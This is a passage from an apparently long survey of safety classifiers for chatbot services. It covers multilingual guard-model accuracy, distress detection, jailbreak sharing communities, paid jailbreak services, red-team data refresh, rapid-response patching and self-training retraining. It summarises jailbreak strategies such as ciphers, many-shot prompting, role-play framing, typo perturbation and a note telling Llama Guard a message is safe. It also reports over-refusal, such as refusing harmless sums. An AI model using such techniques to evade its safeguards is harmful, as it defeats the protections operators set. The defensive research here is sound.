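People also mix languages, or write Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's language-detection software often mislabels such text, so for India they recorded only whether a conversation was in English. An operator with a separate threshold for each language would also have difficulty deciding which one to apply to such text.

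A separate threshold for each language is attractive because the same score can mean different things in different languages. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless English messages follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful ones follow a similar curve with an average of 4.4. A threshold of 3.1 then gives 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose users then start writing in two more languages. In language A, every score is one point lower than it would be in English. In language B, the scores for harmful and harmless messages overlap more, because harmful messages average only 3.1 and the standard deviation for harmless ones is 1.2.

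| Language and threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, 3.1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Language A, 3.1 | 62% | 0.002% |
| Language A, 2.1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Language B, 3.1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Language B, 3.7 | 27% | 0.1% |

Changing the threshold completely solves the problem for language A. In language B, the English threshold misses half the harmful messages and flags five times as many harmless ones. Raising the threshold removes the extra false alarms, but the classifier then misses nearly three quarters of the harmful messages. Fixing both problems would require a better classifier.

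The operator needs labelled examples in the new language to find out which case applies. Measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% with any confidence takes at least 10,000 of them. Harmful examples are even harder to collect from a small group of users, and the operator also has to find labellers who speak the language.

### Tests of guard models by language

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, took English collections of labelled prompts and ran them through Google Translate into eight other languages. They grouped the languages by how much text each has on the web: Chinese, German and Russian have the most, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian have less, and Bengali and Swahili have the least. The table shows F1 for Aegis-Defensive, a version of Llama Guard with further training:

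| Collection | English | Chinese, German, Russian | Arabic, Korean, Indonesian | Bengali, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| *ToxicChat* | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Each row uses the same prompts and labels, so a changing base rate can't explain the decline, though it did for the Italian tweets and the Reddit posts. Some of the decline may come from bad translations. The biggest drop is on *ToxicChat*, where false alarms lower precision the most because few prompts are toxic. This fits with Yang and colleagues also having found that Aegis-Defensive had a high false positive rate in the languages with the least text.

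Over-flagging can look like an improvement when every prompt in a test set counts as harmful, because a classifier can't raise a false alarm and scores better the more it flags. On XSafety, a collection that Yang and colleagues treated as entirely unsafe, Aegis-Defensive scored 0.68 in English and 0.73 in other languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, made their own safety labels for XSafety, and with those the same classifier scored 0.67 in English and only 0.35 in other languages. An operator who tests a new language only on known attacks could easily mistake over-flagging for improvement, and needs to test ordinary harmless messages in that language as well.

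WildGuard's developers trained it on English safety data, so its results in other languages are the closest evidence of what happens when users begin writing in a new language after launch. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports its F1 scores on *RTP-LX*, a collection of toxic and harmless prompts in about 40 languages, as 0.94 in English, 0.80 in Spanish, 0.64 in Russian, 0.42 in Indonesian and 0.17 in Arabic. The Spanish score suggests that the underlying language model helped WildGuard apply much of what it had learned in English. However, an operator who tested only Spanish before expanding abroad would have greatly overestimated WildGuard's performance in Arabic.

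A classifier can also perform poorly in a language its developer lists as supported. Llama Guard 3 supports Thai, but Kumar and colleagues found that it caught only 11.5% of the toxic messages in a collection of Thai tweets. It caught 40% in one English collection and 27% in another, so language explains only part of the low detection rate. Differing definitions of harm may explain the rest, since Llama Guard's categories cover crimes and other serious harms, and many toxic tweets are merely rude. When Yang and colleagues added the *RTP-LX* test collection's own definition of harm to the prompt of an older version, Llama Guard 2, the classifier's F1 on that collection rose from 0.40 to 0.53 in English and from 0.36 to 0.52 in other languages.

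Yang and colleagues tested four guard models on MultiJail, a collection of harmful prompts, in English, in other single languages, and in mixtures of several languages. MD-Judge scored 0.92 in English, 0.37 in other single languages and 0.50 on the mixed prompts. The other three models scored about as well on mixed prompts as in single non-English languages, or slightly better. The mixed prompts may contain enough English for the models to recognize the harm. But researchers generated these prompts with GPT-4, and they may bear little resemblance to how people in Lagos or Mumbai write.

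### Translation and larger models

One apparent solution is to translate every message into English and keep the English classifier. Work by Kumar and colleagues offers some support for this. They machine-translated English training data into 16 languages and asked bilingual people to judge 50 examples per language. The labels for the originals and the translations agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges agreed much less with one another about what was harmful, at 0.46, so translation seems to have changed the labels less often than using a different judge would have.

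However, those translations were from English, while an operator would translate into English. Most of the public test sets also consist of messages translated from English. These contain only ideas that English can express, so translating them back would largely recover the originals. A translator would therefore probably do better in these tests than on live traffic, which contains slang, misspellings and Hindi in Latin letters. If the translator mistranslates a disguised request that the main model can interpret, the classifier evaluates the wrong text. The operator also has to pay for another model, and every user has to wait for it.

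Another weakness of translated training data is that it keeps the topics of the English original. Kumar and colleagues combined 1.47 million translated examples with 0.43 million from real multilingual chats. Non-violent crime and hate were the most common harms in the translated data, while sex crimes and sexual content were the most common in the real chats. Kumar and colleagues report that adding the real chats made their classifiers more robust across different kinds of data. The people in those chats had chosen to use public research demos, so a company's own users may want different things. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, still found significant gaps for languages with a moderate amount of text.

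A larger multilingual classifier is the other obvious candidate. The table gives F1 on *RTP-LX* for two families of multilingual guard models. The PolyGuard scores come from Kumar and colleagues, and the Qwen3Guard scores come from *OpenGuardrails*. The other languages may differ between families, so scores are comparable only across model sizes within a family.

| Model | Parameters | English | Other languages |
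|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 0.90 | about 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Increasing model size greatly improved results in languages other than English but barely changed them in English. An operator who tests only in English might therefore switch to a smaller, cheaper classifier without noticing that it performs worse in other languages. The improvement stopped at 4 billion parameters, leaving a gap of about 0.08 between English and other languages. On XSafety, the larger PolyGuard model scored 0.72 in English but only 0.35 in other languages, even though its developers had trained it on 16 languages besides English.

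Qwen3Guard also has something like an adjustable threshold. It labels some texts "controversial", and the operator can count these as unsafe (strict mode, used in the table) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark for its average scores. An operator can find out which mode is better only by labelling some messages, so the averages are somewhat better than an operator should expect in a language that is new to the traffic.

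Translating messages and using a larger model are both better than relying on an English classifier alone. When a language suddenly becomes common, translation is a reasonable stopgap while the operator collects real messages and has native speakers label them. The operator needs those labels with either approach to check whether it is working.

### Distress as a new kind of traffic

People in distress are not usually trying to get past a classifier. They may write for hours about a breakup or a debt before mentioning suicide, and a bare refusal is seldom the right response. A classifier trained to recognise requests for weapons or hateful insults has learned little about such conversations.

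OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described two separate failures. The first was a weakness in the main model's training that could make its safeguards less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. The second was in the classifiers, which had let through some content that they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity. OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds but gave no error rates from before or after.

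A lower threshold only helps if the warning signs are in the text that the classifier scores. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is normally harmless, but it is worrying if the same person described wanting to die an hour earlier. A classifier that reads one message at a time must give the question the same score in both cases.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 100 expressing conversations from each of four countries and found that nearly all included a request for information, advice or help with a task, rather than only emotion. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Most of these conversations were not about a crisis, so a classifier that flagged every personal disclosure would raise many false alarms. But if it checked only the final request, it would miss the few conversations that were about a crisis.

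In September 2025 OpenAI said it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. A false alarm uses some extra computing time and perhaps slows the answer, much like a false alarm from Anthropic's probe, so the operator can set a lower threshold for rerouting than for blocking.

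The following month, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about a million people a week, based on the 700 million users it had counted that summer. At the same time, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. Any training set assembled before then would have had few labels for those categories.

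After updating ChatGPT's main model, OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65% less common in live traffic about suicide and self-harm. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's responses acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures measure the main model's responses, not how many people in distress the classifiers missed. The judgments are also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

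In May 2026 OpenAI extended the system to warning signs spread over several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In difficult tests that ran over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%.

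It also did not break the results down by language, which would be useful because personal conversations are less likely to be in English. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian sample, 69% of expressing conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which users asked ChatGPT to carry out a task. Most of this gap reflects the subjects people discuss, but some of it remains when the subject is the same. Among Indian conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth, 71% of the expressing ones were in English, compared with 81% of the rest. An operator that tests its distress classifier only in English would leave out nearly a third of the expressing conversations in a sample like this one.

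## Jailbreak communities and the refresh of red-team data, 2023 to 2026

Many users try to get past classifiers. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that at least 21% of participants had tried a jailbreak. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for specific information were about equally common motives. Users can copy jailbreaks that others post online, and operators can collect the same posts to train their classifiers.

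### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% posted only one, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The busiest user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and adapted them as new models came out.

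Shen and colleagues then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording. They call these groups "communities", although the members are texts, not people. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, each of these small groups came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while each of the larger ones came from 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days. These periods run from the first posting of any version to the last, so they don't show that a jailbreak still worked at the end.

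People also changed where they shared jailbreaks. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites where people publish and search for prompts, such as FlowGPT, supplied more than 75%. Jailbreaks usually reached these websites last, an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. An operator who watched Reddit and Discord would therefore have had about three weeks to prepare. But one group of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to a website, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post them publicly in case they attracted attention.

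Shen and colleagues also tested how well OpenAI's updates worked against these jailbreaks. They took five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's rules restricted. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered. The rate without a jailbreak is high because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the model often answered anyway.

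| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | With a jailbreak, average | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, although many were on public forums by then. In November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly. It even refused to do a simple sum when the request included one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves.

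The safeguard may have depended too much on the exact wording of known jailbreaks. Putting typos in 5% of the words raised the attacks' average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. The safeguard therefore missed slightly altered attacks while also refusing harmless sums. An operator who trains a classifier on a list of known jailbreaks, without variants or harmless counterexamples, would probably see the same errors.

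### Forums, paid services and uncensored models

Measurements since 2023 are less thorough. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 different attacks from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit. Gasmi and colleagues did not monitor sites like FlowGPT, so these figures don't show that sharing had moved back to the forums. The percentages are also only a rough guide, because another passage in the paper gives the number of distinct attacks as 2,800.

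Researchers tried 71 ways of rewriting each attack on nine commercial models, and 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Some rewrites may have broken attacks that worked in their original form, so these rates aren't comparable with the 2023 rates.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, measured features such as length, vocabulary and predictability in about 104,000 conversations from public collections. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary conversations, and in WildChat they did not become more complex over time. The researchers therefore dispute the idea of an escalating arms race.

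Creo and colleagues counted any conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software scored the user's messages as toxic. This rule counts insults as jailbreak attempts and misses harmful requests that are worded politely and hidden in a story. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had shared as jailbreaks. They found that these prompts were 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones, and longest in the months when OpenAI released updated models. Their study is better evidence about people who set out to evade safeguards, though it covers only one year.

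In December 2025 Reddit banned its largest jailbreak forum, and operators lost one of the easiest places to find new attacks. The forum had about 13,500 users when Shen and colleagues collected their data, and PiunikaWeb (2025) later reported over 229,000.

By 2026 some jailbreaks were also commercial products. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, reports that a hacker had turned a way around Claude's restrictions into a paid service, and that criminals were testing and spreading the method. In August, Todd described a subscription chatbot for criminals called Kriminal in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. A seller has a strong reason to keep the jailbreak's wording secret, since customers would stop paying if Grok's developer blocked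 it. But the customers' requests still pass through Grok, so the developer could find the jailbreak by sampling live traffic.

Other criminals avoid jailbreaks by using uncensored models, which people can run without the original developer's safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings involving such models on three underground forums. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that a seller offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. An operator who sees fewer jailbreak attempts therefore can't assume that fewer people want harmful help, because some may have switched to uncensored models.

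### From a new attack to a retrained classifier

Operators add newly found attacks to a classifier's data through a red-team data refresh, which has six steps when done carefully:

1. Find an attack that gets past the classifier.
2. Confirm that it produces harmful help.
3. Generate variants with other wordings and other harmful requests.
4. Add harmless messages that resemble the attack.
5. Retrain the classifier on the new examples along with the old ones.
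6. Test it on old attacks and ordinary traffic before release.

Besides forums and live traffic, operators can collect attacks through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The operator can learn of an attack before it becomes public, and the person who found it can explain how it works. These reports can also be reused. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) turned its 28 test jailbreaks into templates that could be applied to any question. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, from red-teamers at the UK and US AI safety institutes, and from published research.

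Of those 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the text with a cipher. The large groups that Shen and colleagues found on public sites relied more on invented characters, fictional settings and false claims about the model's rules. An operator who trained on only one of these collections would be poorly prepared for the other. Bounty reports also can't show how common an attack is, since one report may describe an attack that nobody else has tried or one that thousands use every day.

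Monitoring software can find some new attacks without anyone reporting them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested an alarm on streams of prompts in which the source of the jailbreaks suddenly changed. The alarm detected 47% of changes to an unfamiliar source, with no false alarms on streams that stayed the same. A more sensitive setting detected 57% but raised false alarms on 1.9% of the unchanged streams. Because the alarm missed about half of the new sources even in this test, it can supplement bounties and sampling but not replace them.

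The next step, confirming that an attack worked, is hard because a model may appear to comply but give a vague or useless answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used several language models together to judge answers. This method missed 16.4% of the answers that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those that didn't.

If an operator has 1,000 answers to possible jailbreaks and 100 of them are harmful, an automatic judge with those error rates would flag about 425 as harmful, but only 84 of those would be. Training an output classifier on all 425 would make it block many harmless answers. The errors would matter less for an input classifier, because a failed jailbreak is usually still a request for harmful help, but the operator might spend weeks on attacks that don't work.

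Better judges reduce this problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six methods of judging answers and found that they differed substantially even when they used the same language model. The most accurate methods split the decision into parts, for example by checking first whether the answer was a refusal and then how specific and convincing it was. Users' votes can also help. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. An operator could have used these votes to decide which jailbreaks to test first.

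Training a classifier on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks keeps it from treating a style of writing as proof of harm. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and role-play. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses training examples that separate a request's goal from its framing. One asks for a film script in the style of a jailbreak, but the character only wants to protect creative work from piracy. The harmless rewrites by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators served the same purpose for hate-speech classifiers.

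Operators need to test a classifier on old attacks because it can lose what it learned earlier. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, retraining on the newest messages made the filter forget words that spammers had used before. Operators can keep their own archive of attacks or use a public one, such as the collection of 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources in *SoK* (2025). Such archives soon become dated. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) still relied heavily on Shen and colleagues' 1,405 prompts from 2022 and 2023. A classifier that does well on old prompts has kept its earlier gains but may still miss current attacks.

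### One example and a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a classifier can learn from very few examples of an attack. They assumed that an operator can identify harmful answers only after they are given, perhaps through slow human review. The operator must then use those examples to block the next attempts.

Their benchmark contains six kinds of jailbreak. For each, they tested attacks of the same form as the examples and a variant that the defense had not seen:

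| Strategy | Form in the examples | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rewording | A language model rewords the request until it works | Adds misspellings and translated words |
| Another task as disguise | The request is inside code or a table | The request is inside a paragraph |
| Changed rules | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds a second instruction to comply |
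| Many examples | The prompt shows the model complying many times | Shows it complying more often |
| Gradual escalation | The conversation approaches the topic in steps | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | The request is in one of two simple codes | The request is in Morse code |

Peng and colleagues protected three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) with Llama Guard 2, which checked each prompt before the model received it. The training examples and the two tests used different harmful requests, so a defense couldn't succeed by memorising topics.

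Llama Guard 2 initially blocked the attack with many examples every time. Peng and colleagues got past the classifier by adding a note to each example saying that the message was safe. Llama Guard 2 is itself a language model that follows instructions, so attackers can sometimes give instructions to the classifier as well as to the model behind it.

To turn one jailbreak into many, they had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarise how it worked and apply the same strategy to a different harmful request. They generated 1,000 variants for each strategy and compared five ways of using them:

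- Fine-tuning: retrain Llama Guard 2 on the attacks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Text patterns: have a language model write search patterns, and block any prompt that matches one.
- Embeddings: train a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts, like those that Clio uses for grouping.
- Similar examples: show Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks or variants most like each new prompt.
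- Added instructions: attach a short text to the user's prompt that reminds the main model of its principles.

Fine-tuning worked best. After a single example of each strategy, attacks of the same form succeeded 99.6% less often, and unseen variants succeeded 93.6% less often. If half of all attacks had succeeded at first, about 1 in 500 of the same form and 1 in 30 of the unseen variants would still succeed. Text patterns also cut the success rate of attacks of the same form more than fifteenfold but did much worse on the variants, as expected of a method that matches wording. Most methods improved with more examples.

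With no variants, the fine-tuned classifier let through an average of 12% of familiar and unseen attacks. This fell to about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. More variants also improved text patterns and embeddings, but only cut the success rate of attacks against them by about half.

The quality of the jailbreak variants had a less consistent effect. Peng and colleagues wrote variants with models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, though not every stronger model did better than a weaker one. Stronger models hardly improved the other defenses.

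Some variants were not attacks. In one case, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for bomb instructions, but it wrote a prompt asking how to build a device to warn a community in an emergency. If an operator labels such a prompt as harmful, the classifier learns to block a harmless request because of its style. A second model could check each variant for a harmful goal before it enters the training data.

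All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts, although Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Fine-tuning produced the smallest increase, partly because they adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The training data also included WildChat prompts, which were probably new to Llama Guard 2, so some of the benefit may come from training on that collection. The version of WildChat they used had been filtered for inappropriate content, so it may have contained few of the borderline prompts that a retrained classifier is most likely to refuse.

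The benchmark also doesn't include a seventh strategy for which the classifier had no example. Morse code is new to a classifier trained on two other ciphers, but it is still a cipher. The attackers never respond to the retrained classifier, because Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defense worked might design new strategies around it. The results don't show how long the protection lasts, but they are good evidence that an operator can quickly block close variants of a known attack, which is more than Dinan and colleagues achieved with rounds of 1,000 human-written attacks.

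### When a fast patch is enough

Fast patching works best against jailbreaks that many people reuse. The large groups in Shen and colleagues' data circulated for an average of 208 days, so a patch within a week would have covered nearly the whole period. A patch after two months would have come too late for the average small group, which circulated for 42 days. Peng and colleagues' method makes patching within a week plausible, because it needs only one example of an attack and retrains on 10,000 to 12,000 prompts. An operator still has to find the attack and test the new classifier, which may take longer than the training.

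In 2026 a single jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result against a known attack, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

Private attacks are the hardest to patch because the operator may never see an example. Peng and colleagues argue that monitoring and bug bounties can still help if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Some well-meaning users probably do use similar methods, since the same few ideas recur on public forums. But a criminal who sells access, or a group that keeps its jailbreak on a closed Discord server, has an incentive to look for something that bounty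 hunters haven't reported. A bounty therefore protects best against attacks that several people are likely to discover independently.

Patching also comes too late if one success can cause severe harm. If people use a jailbreak to write insults, blocking it after three days still prevents most of the harm that would have followed. But blocking it can't take back an answer that gave someone the missing step in making a weapon. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that fast patching is more useful when an attacker needs a long series of answers or first tries a jailbreak on minor requests. For the most dangerous topics, operators need classifiers that block unfamiliar attacks from the start, such as those trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules.

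Frequent patches can also make refusals accumulate. This is unavoidable with text patterns unless someone removes old ones, because a new pattern can block more prompts but never fewer. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1% and each refresh adds 0.01 percentage points, too little to look like a problem on its own. After fifty refreshes the rate is 0.6%, and a service with a million messages a day wrongly flags about 6,000 of them instead of 1,000.

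An operator can prevent this by raising the threshold after each refresh until the false positive rate returns to 0.1%. Raising the threshold loses some recall, which is one more reason to rerun the tests on old attacks at the new threshold. Even with an overall rate of 0.1%, one kind of traffic can have many false alarms, as with the new group of users in the earlier example. Role-play is especially at risk because so many jailbreaks resemble it, so the operator should measure its false positive rate separately.

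## How often to retrain: tests on time-ordered traffic, 2025 to 2026

Operators can retrain a classifier on recent traffic at regular intervals to keep up with changes that nobody reports, such as small rewordings of old jailbreaks or new topics in ordinary chats. Updating it only after someone finds a new attack would miss these changes. The main test of how often to retrain is *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Piet and colleagues.

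### Ten months of jailbreaks

The benchmark covers February to December 2023 and contains 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The researchers could not test on a provider's traffic for privacy reasons, so they estimated each jailbreak's popularity from votes in archived copies of JailbreakChat. They found 76 reusable templates there and drew ten jailbreaks for each day, giving 3,000 prompts. About half the draws imitated novices, choosing templates in proportion to their votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, choosing whichever templates were gaining votes fastest. Roughly 900 more jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. Nearly every jailbreak carried a different harmful request, so a detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

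Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of prompts and tested it on the later ones. They compared several update schedules by their false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks missed, at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Update schedule | Missed, whole test period | Missed, last month |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Weekly, with true labels | 0.3% | – |
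| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Monthly, with the detector's own labels | – | 0.3% |

Without retraining, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining removed almost all of that increase, and it worked as well without human labels as with them.

The table gives weaker evidence on whether to retrain weekly or monthly. The last month probably contains 300 to 400 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 0.3% is about one jailbreak, and a real difference between the two schedules could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also ran the last-month comparison only once. They repeated the main comparison ten times, and the unchanged detector's result over the whole period was uncertain by two percentage points either way.

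### A detector that trains its successor

Self-training uses a detector's own labels to train the next version. Each week, the current detector labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless. The researchers add these prompts to all the earlier data, treat the labels as correct, and train the next detector on the combined set. Only the first month of data needs human labels.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can reinforce its confident errors. Suppose it gives a new jailbreak a score of 0.02 out of 1. The jailbreak enters the training data labeled as harmless, so the next detector learns to pass it, and next week's copies enter the data with the same wrong label. More frequent retraining then makes the detector score these jailbreaks even lower.

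Piet and colleagues did not follow individual wrong labels through the loop, but they did find several conditions under which self-training stopped helping. The miss rates below are at a false positive rate of 1%, with weekly retraining unless the table gives another interval:

| Variation | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: one month of initial human labels | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
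| One week of initial labels | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week, then monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week, then retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Adding only the least certain half of new prompts | 2.0% | 2.2% | – |
| Adding only the least certain tenth | 2.0% | 3.2% | – |
| Training only a final layer on a frozen model | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In every row except the first, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged, though most of these are single runs and some of the differences are small. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training from one week of labels cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, but retraining every two months brought no gain. With true labels, the retraining interval hardly mattered. An operator who relies on self-training therefore has to retrain more often than one who pays for labels, because each detector must label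 the new prompts before they differ too much from what it learned.

The rows on uncertain prompts seem to contradict the malware experiment by Pendlebury and colleagues because the labels came from different sources. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained on the least certain 1% of apps, with the true label for each, and got much of the possible improvement. A self-trained detector uses its own predictions as labels, and these are most likely to be wrong on uncertain prompts.

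### When self-training compounds its errors

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out when this loop is safe for simple linear classifiers. Let s be the furthest that any example moves between two rounds, and let m be the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples. If s is smaller than m, then

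loss after a round ≤ 2 / (1 − s/m) × loss before it + a remainder

The remainder accounts for the limited number of examples and any overlap between the two classes. If examples move by half the margin, the loss can grow up to fourfold in a round, and the limit disappears as the distance they move approaches the full margin. Actual growth may be smaller than this limit, but Kumar, Ma and Liang also constructed a case in which an initial loss of 1% grows to at least 32% after twelve rounds.

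Researchers tested gradual self-training on American high school portraits, with a classifier that labelled students as male or female. It was 98% accurate on photos from the years it had trained on, 1905 to 1935, but 75% accurate on photos from around 1970. Self-training directly on the late photos raised this to 77%, while gradual self-training, which worked forward through the intermediate years, raised it to 84%. The gradual method did not help when the researchers instead mixed in a growing share of late photos. New public jailbreaks often arrive this way, as a growing number of copies of one unfamiliar text. The text's share of traffic may grow slowly, but early copies are as hard to label as later ones.

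The theory also assumes that the share of harmful examples stays constant. Even if it does, a low share is a problem for self-training, because false alarms then make up more of what the detector labels as harmful. About one in six prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* is a jailbreak, so false alarms make up a tiny part of those labels. At the earlier example service, where 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, they would make up about half.

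Malware researchers have seen such a collapse in DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself with its own labels and at first seemed to work well. When *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) tested it with a realistic share of malware, its errors reinforced each other and performance dropped suddenly, according to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025).

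Alam and colleagues designed a more careful version of self-training. It accepts only confident labels, and sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless apps because malware changes faster. The table gives average monthly F1 for a neural network on two collections of Android apps:

| Years covered | Never retrained | Monthly, own labels | Monthly, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
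| 2012 to 2018 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Self-training helped on both collections but recovered less than a third of the possible improvement on the first and less than two thirds on the second. These results are probably a better guide for operators than the near-perfect match between the classifier's own labels and the true labels in *JailbreaksOverTime*, because the malware came from people who were trying to avoid detection. *LFreeDA* (2025), a method for Windows malware, avoids the self-training loop by periodically training a new labelling model from scratch on the original labelled files and recent unlabelled ones.

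No form of self-training can adapt a detector to a change in the rules. If a company forbids something it used to allow, the detector keeps labeling new traffic by the old rule, and later detectors trained on those labels learn the old rule too. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes.

### From 76 templates to a provider's traffic

Live traffic at a large provider is harder to classify in other ways. *JailbreaksOverTime* includes only jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with almost any harmful request. The researchers removed 1,036 role-play prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection because most were long stories written for a single purpose. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. And since most of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, a detector that has learned a template will be tested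 on it many times. The result is good evidence about popular jailbreaks that people copy from a website, but little evidence about attackers who rewrite a prompt until it gets through.

The harmless prompts also all come from WildChat, while nearly all the jailbreaks come from elsewhere, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this can matter, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, then tested them separately on a random fifth of the prompts and on a whole dataset left out of training.

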